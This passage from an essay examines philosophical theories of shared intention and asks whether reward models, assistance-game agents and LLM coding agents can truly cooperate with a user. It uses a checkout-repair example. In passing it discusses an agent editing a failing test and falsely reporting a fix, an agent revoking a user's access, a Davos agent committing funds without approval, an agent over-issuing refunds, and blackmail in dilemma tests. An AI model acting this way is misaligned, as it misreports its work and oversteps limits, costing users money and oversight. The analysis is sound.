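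Michael and Butterfill also describe experiments by Gomez-Lavin and Rachar, in which people thought that someone leaving a joint activity should tell his partner but didn't have to ask permission. That would support a weaker condition than Gilbert's. But the experimenters asked whether he "should" give notice and whether he "has to" ask permission, so the wording may explain some of the difference in the answers.

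### Searle's we-intentions

Bratman builds a shared intention out of ordinary individual ones, and Gilbert adds a joint commitment. The philosopher John Searle argues in *Collective Intentions and Actions* (1990) that the individuals have a special kind of intention, of the form "we intend to do such-and-such". He considers these intentions primitive, meaning that no combination of "I intend" statements is equivalent to them.

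In one of John Searle's examples, people scattered around a park run to a shelter when it starts to rain. Dancers in the same park could make exactly the same movements. Each person running from the rain intends only to reach the shelter, while each dancer runs as part of something that "we" are doing.

Searle also imagines business school graduates who believe that the best way to help humanity is for everyone to pursue their own interests. Each intends to do his part by being selfish, and they all know this about each other, but they aren't cooperating. The example is a problem for theories that require only an intention to do one's part and some beliefs about the others. It is less of a problem for Bratman, because the graduates don't intend their plans to mesh and don't want to help each other.

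Searle's own account has the opposite difficulty. A we-intention exists in one person's head, so someone could have it while hallucinating a partner. If you see a man leaning on a stalled car, you may start pushing with the intention that "we" push it, when he is only stretching his calves before a run. Searle therefore needs a further condition to explain how two people's we-intentions become a shared intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he doesn't provide this condition.

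### Tomasello's account and children's partners

Psychologists have combined these ideas into an account of what children learn to do with other people. Michael Tomasello wrote in 2008 that collaboration depends above all on a joint goal and a joint commitment. The entry on shared intentionality in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science sets out the parts of such an account:

- The partners have a joint goal, and each has an individual role that has to fit with the other's.
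- They attend jointly to whatever matters for the goal, each from his or her own perspective.
- Ideally, they tell each other things that will help with their roles.
- They may begin with a joint commitment ("Want to?" "Sure"), which entitles each to object if the other doesn't do his part or takes more than a fair share of the results.

In the study by Warneken and colleagues described earlier, 18-month-olds tried to get an adult to rejoin a task when he stopped taking part. They may have felt that he was letting them down, or they may just have needed him to make the game work. In 2009, Maria Gräfenhain and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities. In one condition, an adult and a child agreed to play a game together. In the other, the child was already playing and the adult joined in without being asked. In both, the adult then stopped playing. Three-year-olds were more likely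 to wait for her or try to bring her back if they had agreed to play together. Two-year-olds reacted in much the same way in both conditions.

This doesn't quite show that three-year-olds thought the adult owed them anything, because they may just have thought that someone who had agreed to play was more likely to continue. But the researchers also tempted three- and four-year-olds to leave a game themselves. Children who had agreed to play together were more likely to acknowledge that they were leaving, for example by looking at the adult or handing her the toy. Their expectations of the adult can't easily explain this. These gestures are closer to giving notice than to asking permission, and adults in Gomez-Lavin and Rachar's experiments also seemed to expect notice rather than a request for permission.

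### Accounts that ask less of children

Bratman's conditions seem to require a lot of thinking about other minds. Ruth must intend that they paint the house by way of Sam's intention, and both must know that the other knows this. Wilson and Sperber's doubts about whether two-year-olds can reason through layers of intention apply here too. Some psychologists also think that children come to understand minds partly by doing things with other people, but that explanation would be circular if doing things together already required a sophisticated understanding of minds.

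Bratman replies that the contents of these intentions may be implicit. Someone may consciously think only "we're doing this", but be disposed to keep track of what his partner intends and to be annoyed with himself when he gets in her way. And since Bratman's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, children could achieve the same coordination by other means.

Several philosophers have proposed simpler requirements. Deborah Tollefsen replaces common knowledge with joint attention, and replaces thoughts about a partner's plans with the ability to see what she is trying to do as she does it. Stephen Butterfill describes a shared goal, which requires only that each person acts towards the same outcome, expects the other to do so, and expects the outcome to result from what they both do. A toddler helping her father carry a box could meet these conditions. But so could Ruth and Sam while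 he is planning to swap the paint, since each wants the house painted and expects the other to help. This account explains how people can work towards the same outcome, but it doesn't require them to respect each other's plans.

Élisabeth Pacherie's "shared intention lite" relies on team reasoning, in which each person asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what the other will do?" Suppose Ruth and Sam need to start on the same wall because the ladder takes two people. Starting on the shady side is worth 2 to each of them, starting on the sunny side is worth 1, and starting on different sides is worth nothing. If Ruth thinks Sam will choose the shady side with probability p, she does better to choose it herself when:

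2p > 1 − p, or p > 1/3

Standard game theory doesn't determine what p should be, because Sam's choice depends in the same way on what he expects of her. If each expected the other to choose the sunny side, both would be right to choose it. People who reason as a team see that the shady side is best for them both and go there. Each has to think of the two of them as a team and believe that the other does too, but neither needs intentions about the other's intentions.

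### The Imagined We model

Team reasoning doesn't help when two options are equally good for the team. The Imagined We model, which Ning Tang, Stephanie Stacy and colleagues described in 2020, is a computable account of how partners might settle on one without talking. Each agent imagines a single planner, "We", which has one goal and controls everyone's actions. It then repeats these steps:

1. It infers what We wants from what everyone has done so far, including itself.
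2. It chooses a goal according to how likely We is to have it.
3. It works out what everyone should do to reach that goal, and does its own part.

The inference uses Bayes' rule, with g for the goal and a₁ and a₂ for the two agents' actions:

P(g | a₁, a₂) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁, a₂ | g)

This is inverse planning, described earlier, applied to a pair of people as if they were one person. Suppose Ruth and Sam could equally well start at the front of the house or the back, and that someone acting for We would go to the right side nine times in ten. If Ruth goes to the front and Sam to the back, the evidence cancels out:

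front : back = 0.9 × 0.1 : 0.1 × 0.9 = 1 : 1

They choose again, and this time both happen to go to the front:

front : back = 0.9 × 0.9 : 0.1 × 0.1 = 81 : 1

Both now think there is a 99 per cent chance that We wants to start at the front, so they stay there. Their coincidental match has become a joint plan because both saw the same actions and interpreted them in the same way. They have an even chance of matching each time they choose, so the chance that they haven't settled on a side after three rounds is one in eight.

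Tang and colleagues tested the model on simulated hunts in which several targets were equally good and the hunters had to choose the same one. Its agents did better than agents trained by reinforcement learning to maximise a shared reward. Sharing a reward was therefore not enough for those agents to coordinate well.

The model includes a joint goal and subplans that mesh, since each agent plans for both. But each agent imagines its own version of the planner, We, much as each person in Searle's account has his own we-intention. If Sam has seen something that Ruth hasn't, their two versions of We may want different things. An agent could also imagine a We that includes someone who isn't cooperating. The inference gives neither agent a claim on the other, so if Sam walked away, Ruth would only revise her estimate of what We wants.

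### Conditions that can be tested separately

These accounts disagree about which conditions are essential, but researchers can test most of them separately by changing one part of a joint task and watching how a participant responds. Searle's claim isn't in the table because it concerns what kind of mental state an intention is, and people with either kind might behave identically. For the same reason, passing a test shows that something plays the role of the condition, not that the participant has the exact intentions Bratman describes.

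| Condition | What to change | What a participant who meets it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Joint goal | Her own part is finished, but the joint task is failing | Keep working towards the joint result |
| Interlocking intentions | She could get the result by tricking or forcing her partner | Rely on the partner's own willingness instead |
| Meshing subplans | Their plans turn out to conflict | Change her plan or negotiate |
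| Mutual responsiveness | Her partner changes method halfway through | Adjust what she does to fit |
| Mutual support | Her partner gets stuck, and helping would cost little | Help |
| Persistence interdependence | Her partner gives up for good | Stop planning on a joint activity, though she may carry on alone |
| Common knowledge | Both learn a useful fact, either together or separately in private | Take it for granted between them only if they learned it together |
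| Joint commitment | She gets a better offer elsewhere | Ask her partner to release her, or on a weaker version give notice |

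## Which conditions for shared intention learned systems meet

Nadia runs an online shop whose checkout has begun to charge some customers twice. She asks a coding agent to help her find the fault. The agent reads the payment code, writes a list of steps, runs tests and changes files, while she answers its questions and writes to the customers. When the checkout works again, she tells a colleague, "We fixed it." We can use Bratman's and Gilbert's conditions for shared intention to check whether she is right to say "we".

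Nadia's agent is a language-model assistant that plans and uses tools. A reward model, which may have scored such an agent's answers during training, has to be assessed separately. So does an assistance-game agent, which could do the same repair by treating what Nadia wants from her checkout as the hidden θ. The best evidence about assistance-game agents comes from AssistanceZero, which builds houses in Minecraft.

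### Whether the systems have intentions

A reward model takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a number. It takes no later actions that an intention could guide, so it fails this condition under almost any account of intention.

An assistance-game agent has a goal in the sense that it chooses whichever actions score best given its beliefs about θ. But for Bratman, an intention also settles what to do and keeps it settled. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an optimal robot needs to know only the current state and its current belief about θ, so it doesn't need a record of its earlier decisions. It usually sticks to a good plan because the plan stays good, but it drops the plan as soon as another scores slightly higher.

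Language models are the disputed case. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Iwan Williams*, the philosopher Iwan Williams describes looking inside them for states that do the work of intentions. He uses five marks:

- Directive function: a belief that there is beer in the fridge should match the fridge, while an intention to put beer there should change it.
- Distality: people can intend to click their fingers now or to retire in thirty years.
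- Abstraction: an intention to get a well-paid job leaves most of the details open.
- Commitment: an intention chooses between conflicting desires, and people don't reopen the choice without a reason.
- Planning: an intention makes people work out the means to it and rules out plans that conflict with it.

One of his two candidates is the function vector, which Eric Todd and colleagues found by showing models pairs of opposites, such as "rich, poor". An internal pattern seemed to represent the task of giving an opposite. When the researchers inserted that pattern into a model processing only the word "common", the model produced "rare".

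The other candidate comes from Anthropic's research on how Claude writes rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." A representation of "rabbit" was active before the second line began, and it influenced both the last word and the words leading up to it. Maar and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found similar planning in models with as few as a billion parameters. They could change the rhyme in the second line, and the words leading up to it, by altering a model's internal state at the end of the first.

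Williams concludes that these states resemble intentions in several respects, but least in commitment. A person can want to spend the same week in Denmark and in Thailand, but she can't sensibly intend both. Yet representations of other endings, such as "habit", were active alongside "rabbit" and also influenced the line. The model then picks each word partly at random, so another run might end differently.

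He also questions whether the "rabbit" state has a directive function. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping kept its owner's ancestors alive. If a model was trained only to predict other people's text, the "rabbit" state may have developed because it improved predictions, and its effect on the model's own writing may be a side effect. Models that generated text during training are better candidates for having states with a directive function.

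The rhyming evidence is about what happens within a line of verse, but Nadia's agent also writes its plans down. Once "fix the retry code, then add a test" is in the conversation, it can influence everything the agent writes afterwards. A written plan could therefore settle a choice that the internal states left open. To show that it does, researchers would have to offer agents slightly better alternatives partway through a task and see whether they abandon the plan without a good reason.

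#### Intentions as the best explanation

Interpretationists would attribute intentions to a model without looking inside it, because they hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if supposing so explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, show how this view could apply to language models. If a model invents a name for something new, an intention to refer to that thing would explain what the name means. Other new text from the model might get its meaning from the human writing it was trained on, much as a photocopy gets its meaning from the original, but no earlier writer used the invented name for that thing.

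The argument has two premises. The first is that a system has an intention if attributing one explains its behaviour well, and the second is that intentions do explain what models write. This second premise needs care because people attribute intentions very readily. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) recall a classic experiment in which people watched moving triangles and circles and described what they saw as pursuit and fear. An interpretationist can reply that an attribution must predict behaviour better than simpler descriptions do.

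That reply leaves open which intention to attribute. While Nadia's agent works on a failing test, "It intends to stop the double charges" and "It intends to make the test pass" predict the same behaviour. The predictions differ only if the agent can pass the test without fixing the checkout. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem about inferring people's goals from their behaviour applies to machines too. Under interpretationism, it is therefore fairly easy to attribute some intention to the agent, but much harder to establish that it has the one Nadia is relying on.

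In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) look for both internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet key conditions from several theories of representation. Dispositions also matter because a model could represent a working checkout without intending to produce one.

#### The argument from agency

In *Agency and Intentionality* (2025), Tomasello describes psychological agents as feedback control systems that pursue goals, make informed decisions about how to pursue them in the current situation, and monitor whether their behaviour is working. An argument that language models are not such agents needs the further premise that they do none of this. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Michael Tomasello*, a secondary summary, he calls language models "stimulus-driven" and not goal-directed.

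This second premise is plausible for a model that answers one question and stops, but much less so for an agent that changes code, runs a test, reads the error and tries something else. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* compared the routes such an agent took through a grid with the best possible routes. The agent's performance varied with the difficulty of the task but held up when the researchers changed the grid without changing the difficulty. A system that had only learned responses to familiar layouts would probably have done worse after those changes.

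Nadia chose the agent's goal, which is typical according to *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025). People mostly set the end goals of current AI agents, which work out only the sub-goals and plans, whereas animals can also revise their end goals. This limits AI agents' agency, but it doesn't rule out shared intention, since an employee can intend to repair a checkout even if her only reason is that her manager asked her to.

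#### The argument from theory of mind

Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026), takes no position on whether language models have intentions. He argues that they can't have intentions about anyone's mental states. His argument has four main premises:

1. No system can learn causes purely from statistical associations, unless it starts with some causal assumptions.
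2. Standard language models learn from such associations and start with no causal assumptions.
3. Understanding minds requires a causal theory of how states such as beliefs and desires produce behaviour.
4. To assert or request something, a speaker must intend to affect a hearer's mind through her recognition of that intention.

The first premise comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Tiehen illustrates it with church records from Murcia in Spain, where rain was 71 per cent more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. The researchers who studied the records think drought explains both, because people pray during droughts and droughts there tend to end in rain. But the correlation alone would also fit the theory that prayer brings rain.

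If the argument succeeds, it rules out much more than speech acts. Nadia's agent would have no concept of an intention, so it couldn't intend to repair the checkout by way of her intention.

The second premise is the easiest to challenge. Reinforcement learning trains a model on the results of its own outputs, so the model isn't learning only from correlations in other people's text. When a coding agent changes one line and reruns the test, it is doing the kind of experiment that Pearl says can separate causes from correlations. Tiehen could reply that such training teaches a model what makes tests pass, but not what makes people act. That may be true, but it is a claim about particular training methods that experiments could disprove. Tiehen also acknowledges that the third and fourth premises have rivals. People may understand others by simulating them, and a speaker may be able to assert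 something just by expressing a belief.

Test results are mixed. Tiehen cites a study in which GPT-4 answered 93 per cent of questions about six layers of mental states correctly, compared with 82 per cent for people. He suggests that models do this by learning how words such as "belief" go together. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this suggestion in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. They gave GPT-4o two sets of puzzles with the same logic. In one, a character chose between fruit in a nearby box and fruit in a basket fifty steps away, and in the other, between a film starting in 5 minutes and one starting in 90.

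In each setting, GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a model of human reasoning. But its predictions about the fruit were only moderately correlated with its predictions about the films (r = 0.48). The correlation was higher when GPT-4o inferred what the character believed (0.78) and very low when it inferred what he liked (0.18). If GPT-4o had been using one general theory of mind, its answers should have matched across the two settings. The researchers tested a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so these results are poor evidence about today's models and can't show what language models could never learn.

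### Acting through the partner's intention

Suppose Nadia's agent intends that the two of them repair the checkout. Bratman's next condition is that it intends this to happen by way of her intention, and not by tricking or forcing her. Strasser and Wilby, in *The AI-Stance*, give the example of two people making hollandaise sauce, one of them at gunpoint. The sauce may be excellent, but the two people aren't truly collaborating.

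A reward model does not help meet this condition. An assistance-game agent constantly uses Nadia's intentions as evidence about θ, but it has no reason to reach the goal through them. Suppose a working checkout is worth 10, and she has a one in five chance of making an editing mistake that costs 5. The expected value is 9 if she keeps editing and 10 if the agent revokes her access and finishes alone, so the agent will leave her access in place only if she values taking part at more than 1. Developers could include this value in the reward, but the agent would then be giving her something she wants, whereas Ruth intended Sam's painting as part of what they were doing.

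A language-model assistant might also prefer a shortcut. At two o'clock, Nadia's agent could edit the failing test so that it passes and tell her that it has fixed the fault. It would then have her approval but not her informed agreement. Kutasov and colleagues show that developers can train a model to almost never use more extreme methods, such as blackmail, in fictional dilemmas. But a model that avoids coercion may still not intend to succeed through anyone's willing participation.

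The condition applies to Nadia as well, so she must intend the repair partly by way of the agent's intention. If the agent has no intention, then even if she is sincere, she is relying on something that doesn't exist.

### Fitting plans together

The agent plans to rewrite the payment-handling file at three o'clock, and Nadia plans to release an unrelated change to the same file at five. Their subplans don't mesh, because her release would overwrite the agent's work. A reward model has no plans that could conflict with anyone's.

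An assistance-game agent would change its plan if it noticed the clash, because the clash would lower the score. In the best joint plan, the two players' actions fit together by definition. But that plan assumes the players have coordinated in advance, so an agent still learning Nadia's habits may miss the clash.

Nadia's agent can make its plans mesh with hers only if each finds out what the other is planning. It could show her its list of steps before it starts. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) describes an agent that didn't show its user the plan. Sebastian Heyneman asked it to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship, which he couldn't afford. The agent had found a means to his end, but he had never seen or accepted that part of the plan. Ji and colleagues'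 coding agents had much the same fault, since they often acted on the wrong target without asking.

Both kinds of agent do better at mutual responsiveness. AssistanceZero, for example, responded well to people's corrections. If Nadia tells her agent that the fault affects only customers with saved cards, it can drop its other theories at once. The responses must also serve the joint activity, since Bratman's fighting soldiers respond to each other too. AssistanceZero's responses did, because it earned points only for building the house the person wanted. A language-model assistant's responses usually do too, although one that edits the test to please Nadia responds to her without helping the repair. A reward model lacks this responsiveness, because it would give a response the same score whatever she did next.

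The agent can also support her when she gets stuck, for example by explaining an error message she doesn't understand. This is the easiest condition for a system built to help, so meeting it is the weakest evidence that the system shares her intention.

### Whether mutual prediction amounts to common knowledge

Nadia writes in the chat that the payment company's test server is down. She can then add, "Let's do the refunds until it's back," and expect the agent to know that "it" means the server. If she had instead learned of the outage from an email and the agent had learned of it from an error message, both would know that the server was down, but neither could assume that the other knew.

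Predicting each other well might let Nadia and the agent coordinate without common knowledge, but prediction alone does not amount to shared intention. After many afternoons together, each might correctly predict the other's next step 95 per cent of the time, which would be enough to keep them out of each other's way in routine work. However, the stranger on Fifth Avenue could predict the two friends just as accurately without walking with them.

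Prediction is also less useful than common knowledge when something new happens. One message about the server immediately gives both of them a fact to reason from, whereas predictions based on habit can't take the change into account until new habits form. A message that both of them have openly read also supports every layer of "she knows that it knows" at once. Prediction cannot easily supply these layers. If each layer were right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, three layers would all be right only 86 per cent of the time.

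If the agent has always run the tests before changing a file and today it doesn't, Nadia learns that her prediction was wrong. If she and the agent had openly agreed to run the tests first, she could also object that it broke the agreement.

An assistance game assumes much of the common knowledge by definition, so the agent doesn't have to establish it. AssistanceZero predicts what a person will do, but the person has to learn by trial and error how it will interpret her actions.

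A language-model assistant has a better basis for common knowledge because both parties can read the written conversation. But Nadia may skim the agent's messages and never open the test results. During a long job, the software may also shorten the earlier conversation to save space and lose the line about the server. Yao goes further and says that current AI systems cannot take part in genuine common knowledge at all, though he treats this as a starting point and doesn't argue for it at length.

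His claim is most plausible if common knowledge requires thoughts about other people's thoughts, because the doubts about theory of mind then apply. Laing holds that sharing attention depends on a more basic ability to catch and direct it. An agent may have a simple form of that ability if it can write "Look at line 40" and tell from Nadia's reply whether she has looked. Researchers could test this by giving an agent the same fact in either the open conversation or a private file and checking whether it treats the fact as shared only in the first case.

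### What a system could owe

At two o'clock Nadia asked the agent to refund the customers who had paid twice, and it replied, "Sure, I'll do that once the fix is in." At five it had finished the fix but not the refunds. Nadia's request and the agent's reply have the form that Gilbert requires for a joint commitment.

The obligations Gilbert describes aren't moral ones, so arguing that a machine can't have moral duties doesn't rule them out. Fenoglio (2026) makes a stronger objection in *Asymmetric Communication*. He argues that to make a commitment is to have a place in a practice where others can challenge what one does, impose sanctions and withdraw one's entitlements, and where one has to bear the consequences. Language models have no such place, so people carry all the commitments in a conversation with one. On this view, nothing a model does could show that it has made a commitment,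 however capable it becomes. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems the necessary standing.

Nadia can already do some of the things on Fenoglio's list. She can challenge the agent about the refunds, and it will probably explain itself and start on them. She can also restrict what it may do next time. But the agent doesn't seem to lose anything by this. After the Davos incident, Heyneman paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend, and the agent bore none of the expense. Whether a sanction makes an agent worse off depends on whether the agent has interests, which is a question about its nature as well as its place in a practice. Fenoglio's argument therefore relies more on a theory of agency than he suggests.

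Nadia can easily stop the agent from making the refunds, but stopping it may not amount to releasing it. If she writes, "Don't worry about the refunds," the agent will leave them, but it may also leave them if she just closes her laptop. Release makes a difference only if the agent would otherwise have treated the refunds as still to be done. The agent would show something like this if it returned to the refunds without a reminder, or if it wrote, "I've fixed the checkout, but 14 customers are still waiting for refunds." That message would give notice, which people in Gomez-Lavin and Rachar's experiments expected of a partner who was leaving.

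Holding a partner to account requires some agreement about how to judge him. In *Actual or counterfactual?*, Bigelow, Xiang and colleagues asked ten language models to assign responsibility to the members of a team. People consider how much effort each member made and could have made, but the models relied mainly on how much force each member had applied. The difference appeared in judgments of failures. If the repair had gone wrong, Nadia and her agent might therefore have disagreed about who was to blame, even if they had the same facts.

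A joint commitment would also have to bind Nadia. She can go home at five without asking the agent, and it would be odd to think she had wronged it. So even if the agent could owe her the refunds, only the agent would be obligated, and Gilbert's theory requires both of them to be. An assistance-game agent is further from meeting this condition, because if Nadia gave up, it would just recalculate what to do.

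### The verdicts

In the table, "evidence" means that the verdict follows from experiments or from how the system works. "Theory" means that someone with a different account of minds or agency could accept the same facts and disagree with the verdict.

| Condition | Reward model | Assistance-game agent | Language-model assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having intentions | No (evidence) | Has goals, but needn't settle on plans (theory) | Plans ahead (evidence); whether this is intending is disputed (theory) |
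| Intending the activity by way of the partner's intention | No (evidence) | Only if the person values taking part (evidence) | Can learn to avoid coercion (evidence); the rest is disputed (theory) |
| Meshing subplans | No (evidence) | Yes, if it predicts the person well (evidence) | Sometimes; often fails to check (evidence) |
| Mutual responsiveness | No (evidence) | Yes (evidence) | Mostly, within one conversation (evidence) |
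| Common knowledge | No (evidence) | The designer assumes it (evidence) | Has a shared record (evidence); whether it has shared knowledge is disputed (theory) |
| Commitment with obligations | No (evidence) | No (theory) | Can give notice (evidence); probably owes nothing (theory) |

Better experiments could change several of the conclusions about language-model assistants, particularly on meshing subplans. They are less likely to settle whether such a system can have obligations to others.

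### Junior partners

Even if Nadia and her agent do not fully share an intention, saying that she used a tool may understate the agent's part. Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Quasi-Sociality*, propose that some interactions with AI systems fall between using a tool and acting with a proper social partner. They suggest that future language models might be junior participants in asymmetric joint actions, in which the two sides must meet different conditions.

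Strasser and Wilby defend a similar view by rejecting two arguments for excluding machines. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that nobody can have an intention without many related beliefs. To intend to pour coffee, for example, a person must know that coffee is a liquid and that liquids pour. Strasser and Wilby object that children acquire such beliefs gradually, so on Davidson's view their intentions would appear suddenly and mysteriously. Searle held that intentions are biological, like digestion. Strasser and Wilby reply that the agency of living things may be only one kind of agency.

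They then presume that some artificial systems can take part in joint action. But the failure of two objections doesn't establish that, and Fenoglio's objection depends on neither webs of belief nor biology. Their claim that intentional explanations work only within the domain a system was designed for is also dated. It fits a chess program much better than an agent that can repair a checkout and draft an apology to customers.

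The idea that partners can contribute unequally is still useful. A toddler who helps her father carry a box can take part even if only he could explain what they are doing. Similarly, Nadia could hold the larger plan and keep the commitments while the agent responds to her and makes smaller plans. The comparison is imperfect because parents treat toddlers as partners partly to help them become full partners, and Nadia has no such hopes for her agent.

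In *Interacting with Machines*, Schmidt and Loidolt (2023) say that a person and a machine cooperate when they share a goal that the person has set and nobody has fully anticipated what the machine might do. They reserve "social partnership" for parties who are roughly equal. They also warn against assuming that more autonomy would make a machine a partner; in many stories about robots, the machines gain their freedom and turn on their makers.

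### Responsibility for apparent cooperation

Suppose at half past five the agent runs its refund program and refunds every customer from that week, including those who had paid only once. Yao uses Bratman's conditions to help decide who should bear the loss, without claiming that the user and the agent were really cooperating. He argues that AI agents create a "functional illusion" of cooperation. They adjust to feedback, break the user's goal into steps and keep going, so users check the agents' work less than they should. Bratman's conditions help show where the agent's course departs from what the user agreed to.

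Yao connects three kinds of interaction with existing tort law, the part of the law that deals with compensation for harm.

| Kind of interaction | Who decides what | Legal comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | The person controls each step | Defective products and inadequate warnings |
| Joint planning | One side sets the aim or strategy, and the other carries it out | Independent contractors, professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation |
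| Autonomous drift | The agent changes its goals or methods without checking | An employee who departs from his job; strict liability for products |

Either the person or the AI system can lead in joint planning. Heyneman set the aim, and the agent chose how to pursue it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), ChatGPT supplied judicial opinions that didn't exist, and the lawyers cited them in a brief.

These categories apply to stages of an interaction, so one interaction can include more than one category. Nadia and her agent were planning jointly when she asked it to refund the customers who had paid twice. The agent began to drift when it extended the refunds to everyone without asking her. Yao proposes that courts look for that moment in the interaction log, the record of what each side wrote and did. He also proposes a standard for developers that requires an agent to check its constraints, disclose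 its uncertainty, confirm its plans as it goes and keep a usable log.

A practical advantage of the approach is that a court could apply it without deciding whether language models have intentions. But a log can't always show what someone authorised. Yao admits that permission for broad outreach at Davos could be read as including or excluding a sponsorship. If Nadia had written only "Sort out the refunds", a court would have to work out what she meant from the same few words the agent had.
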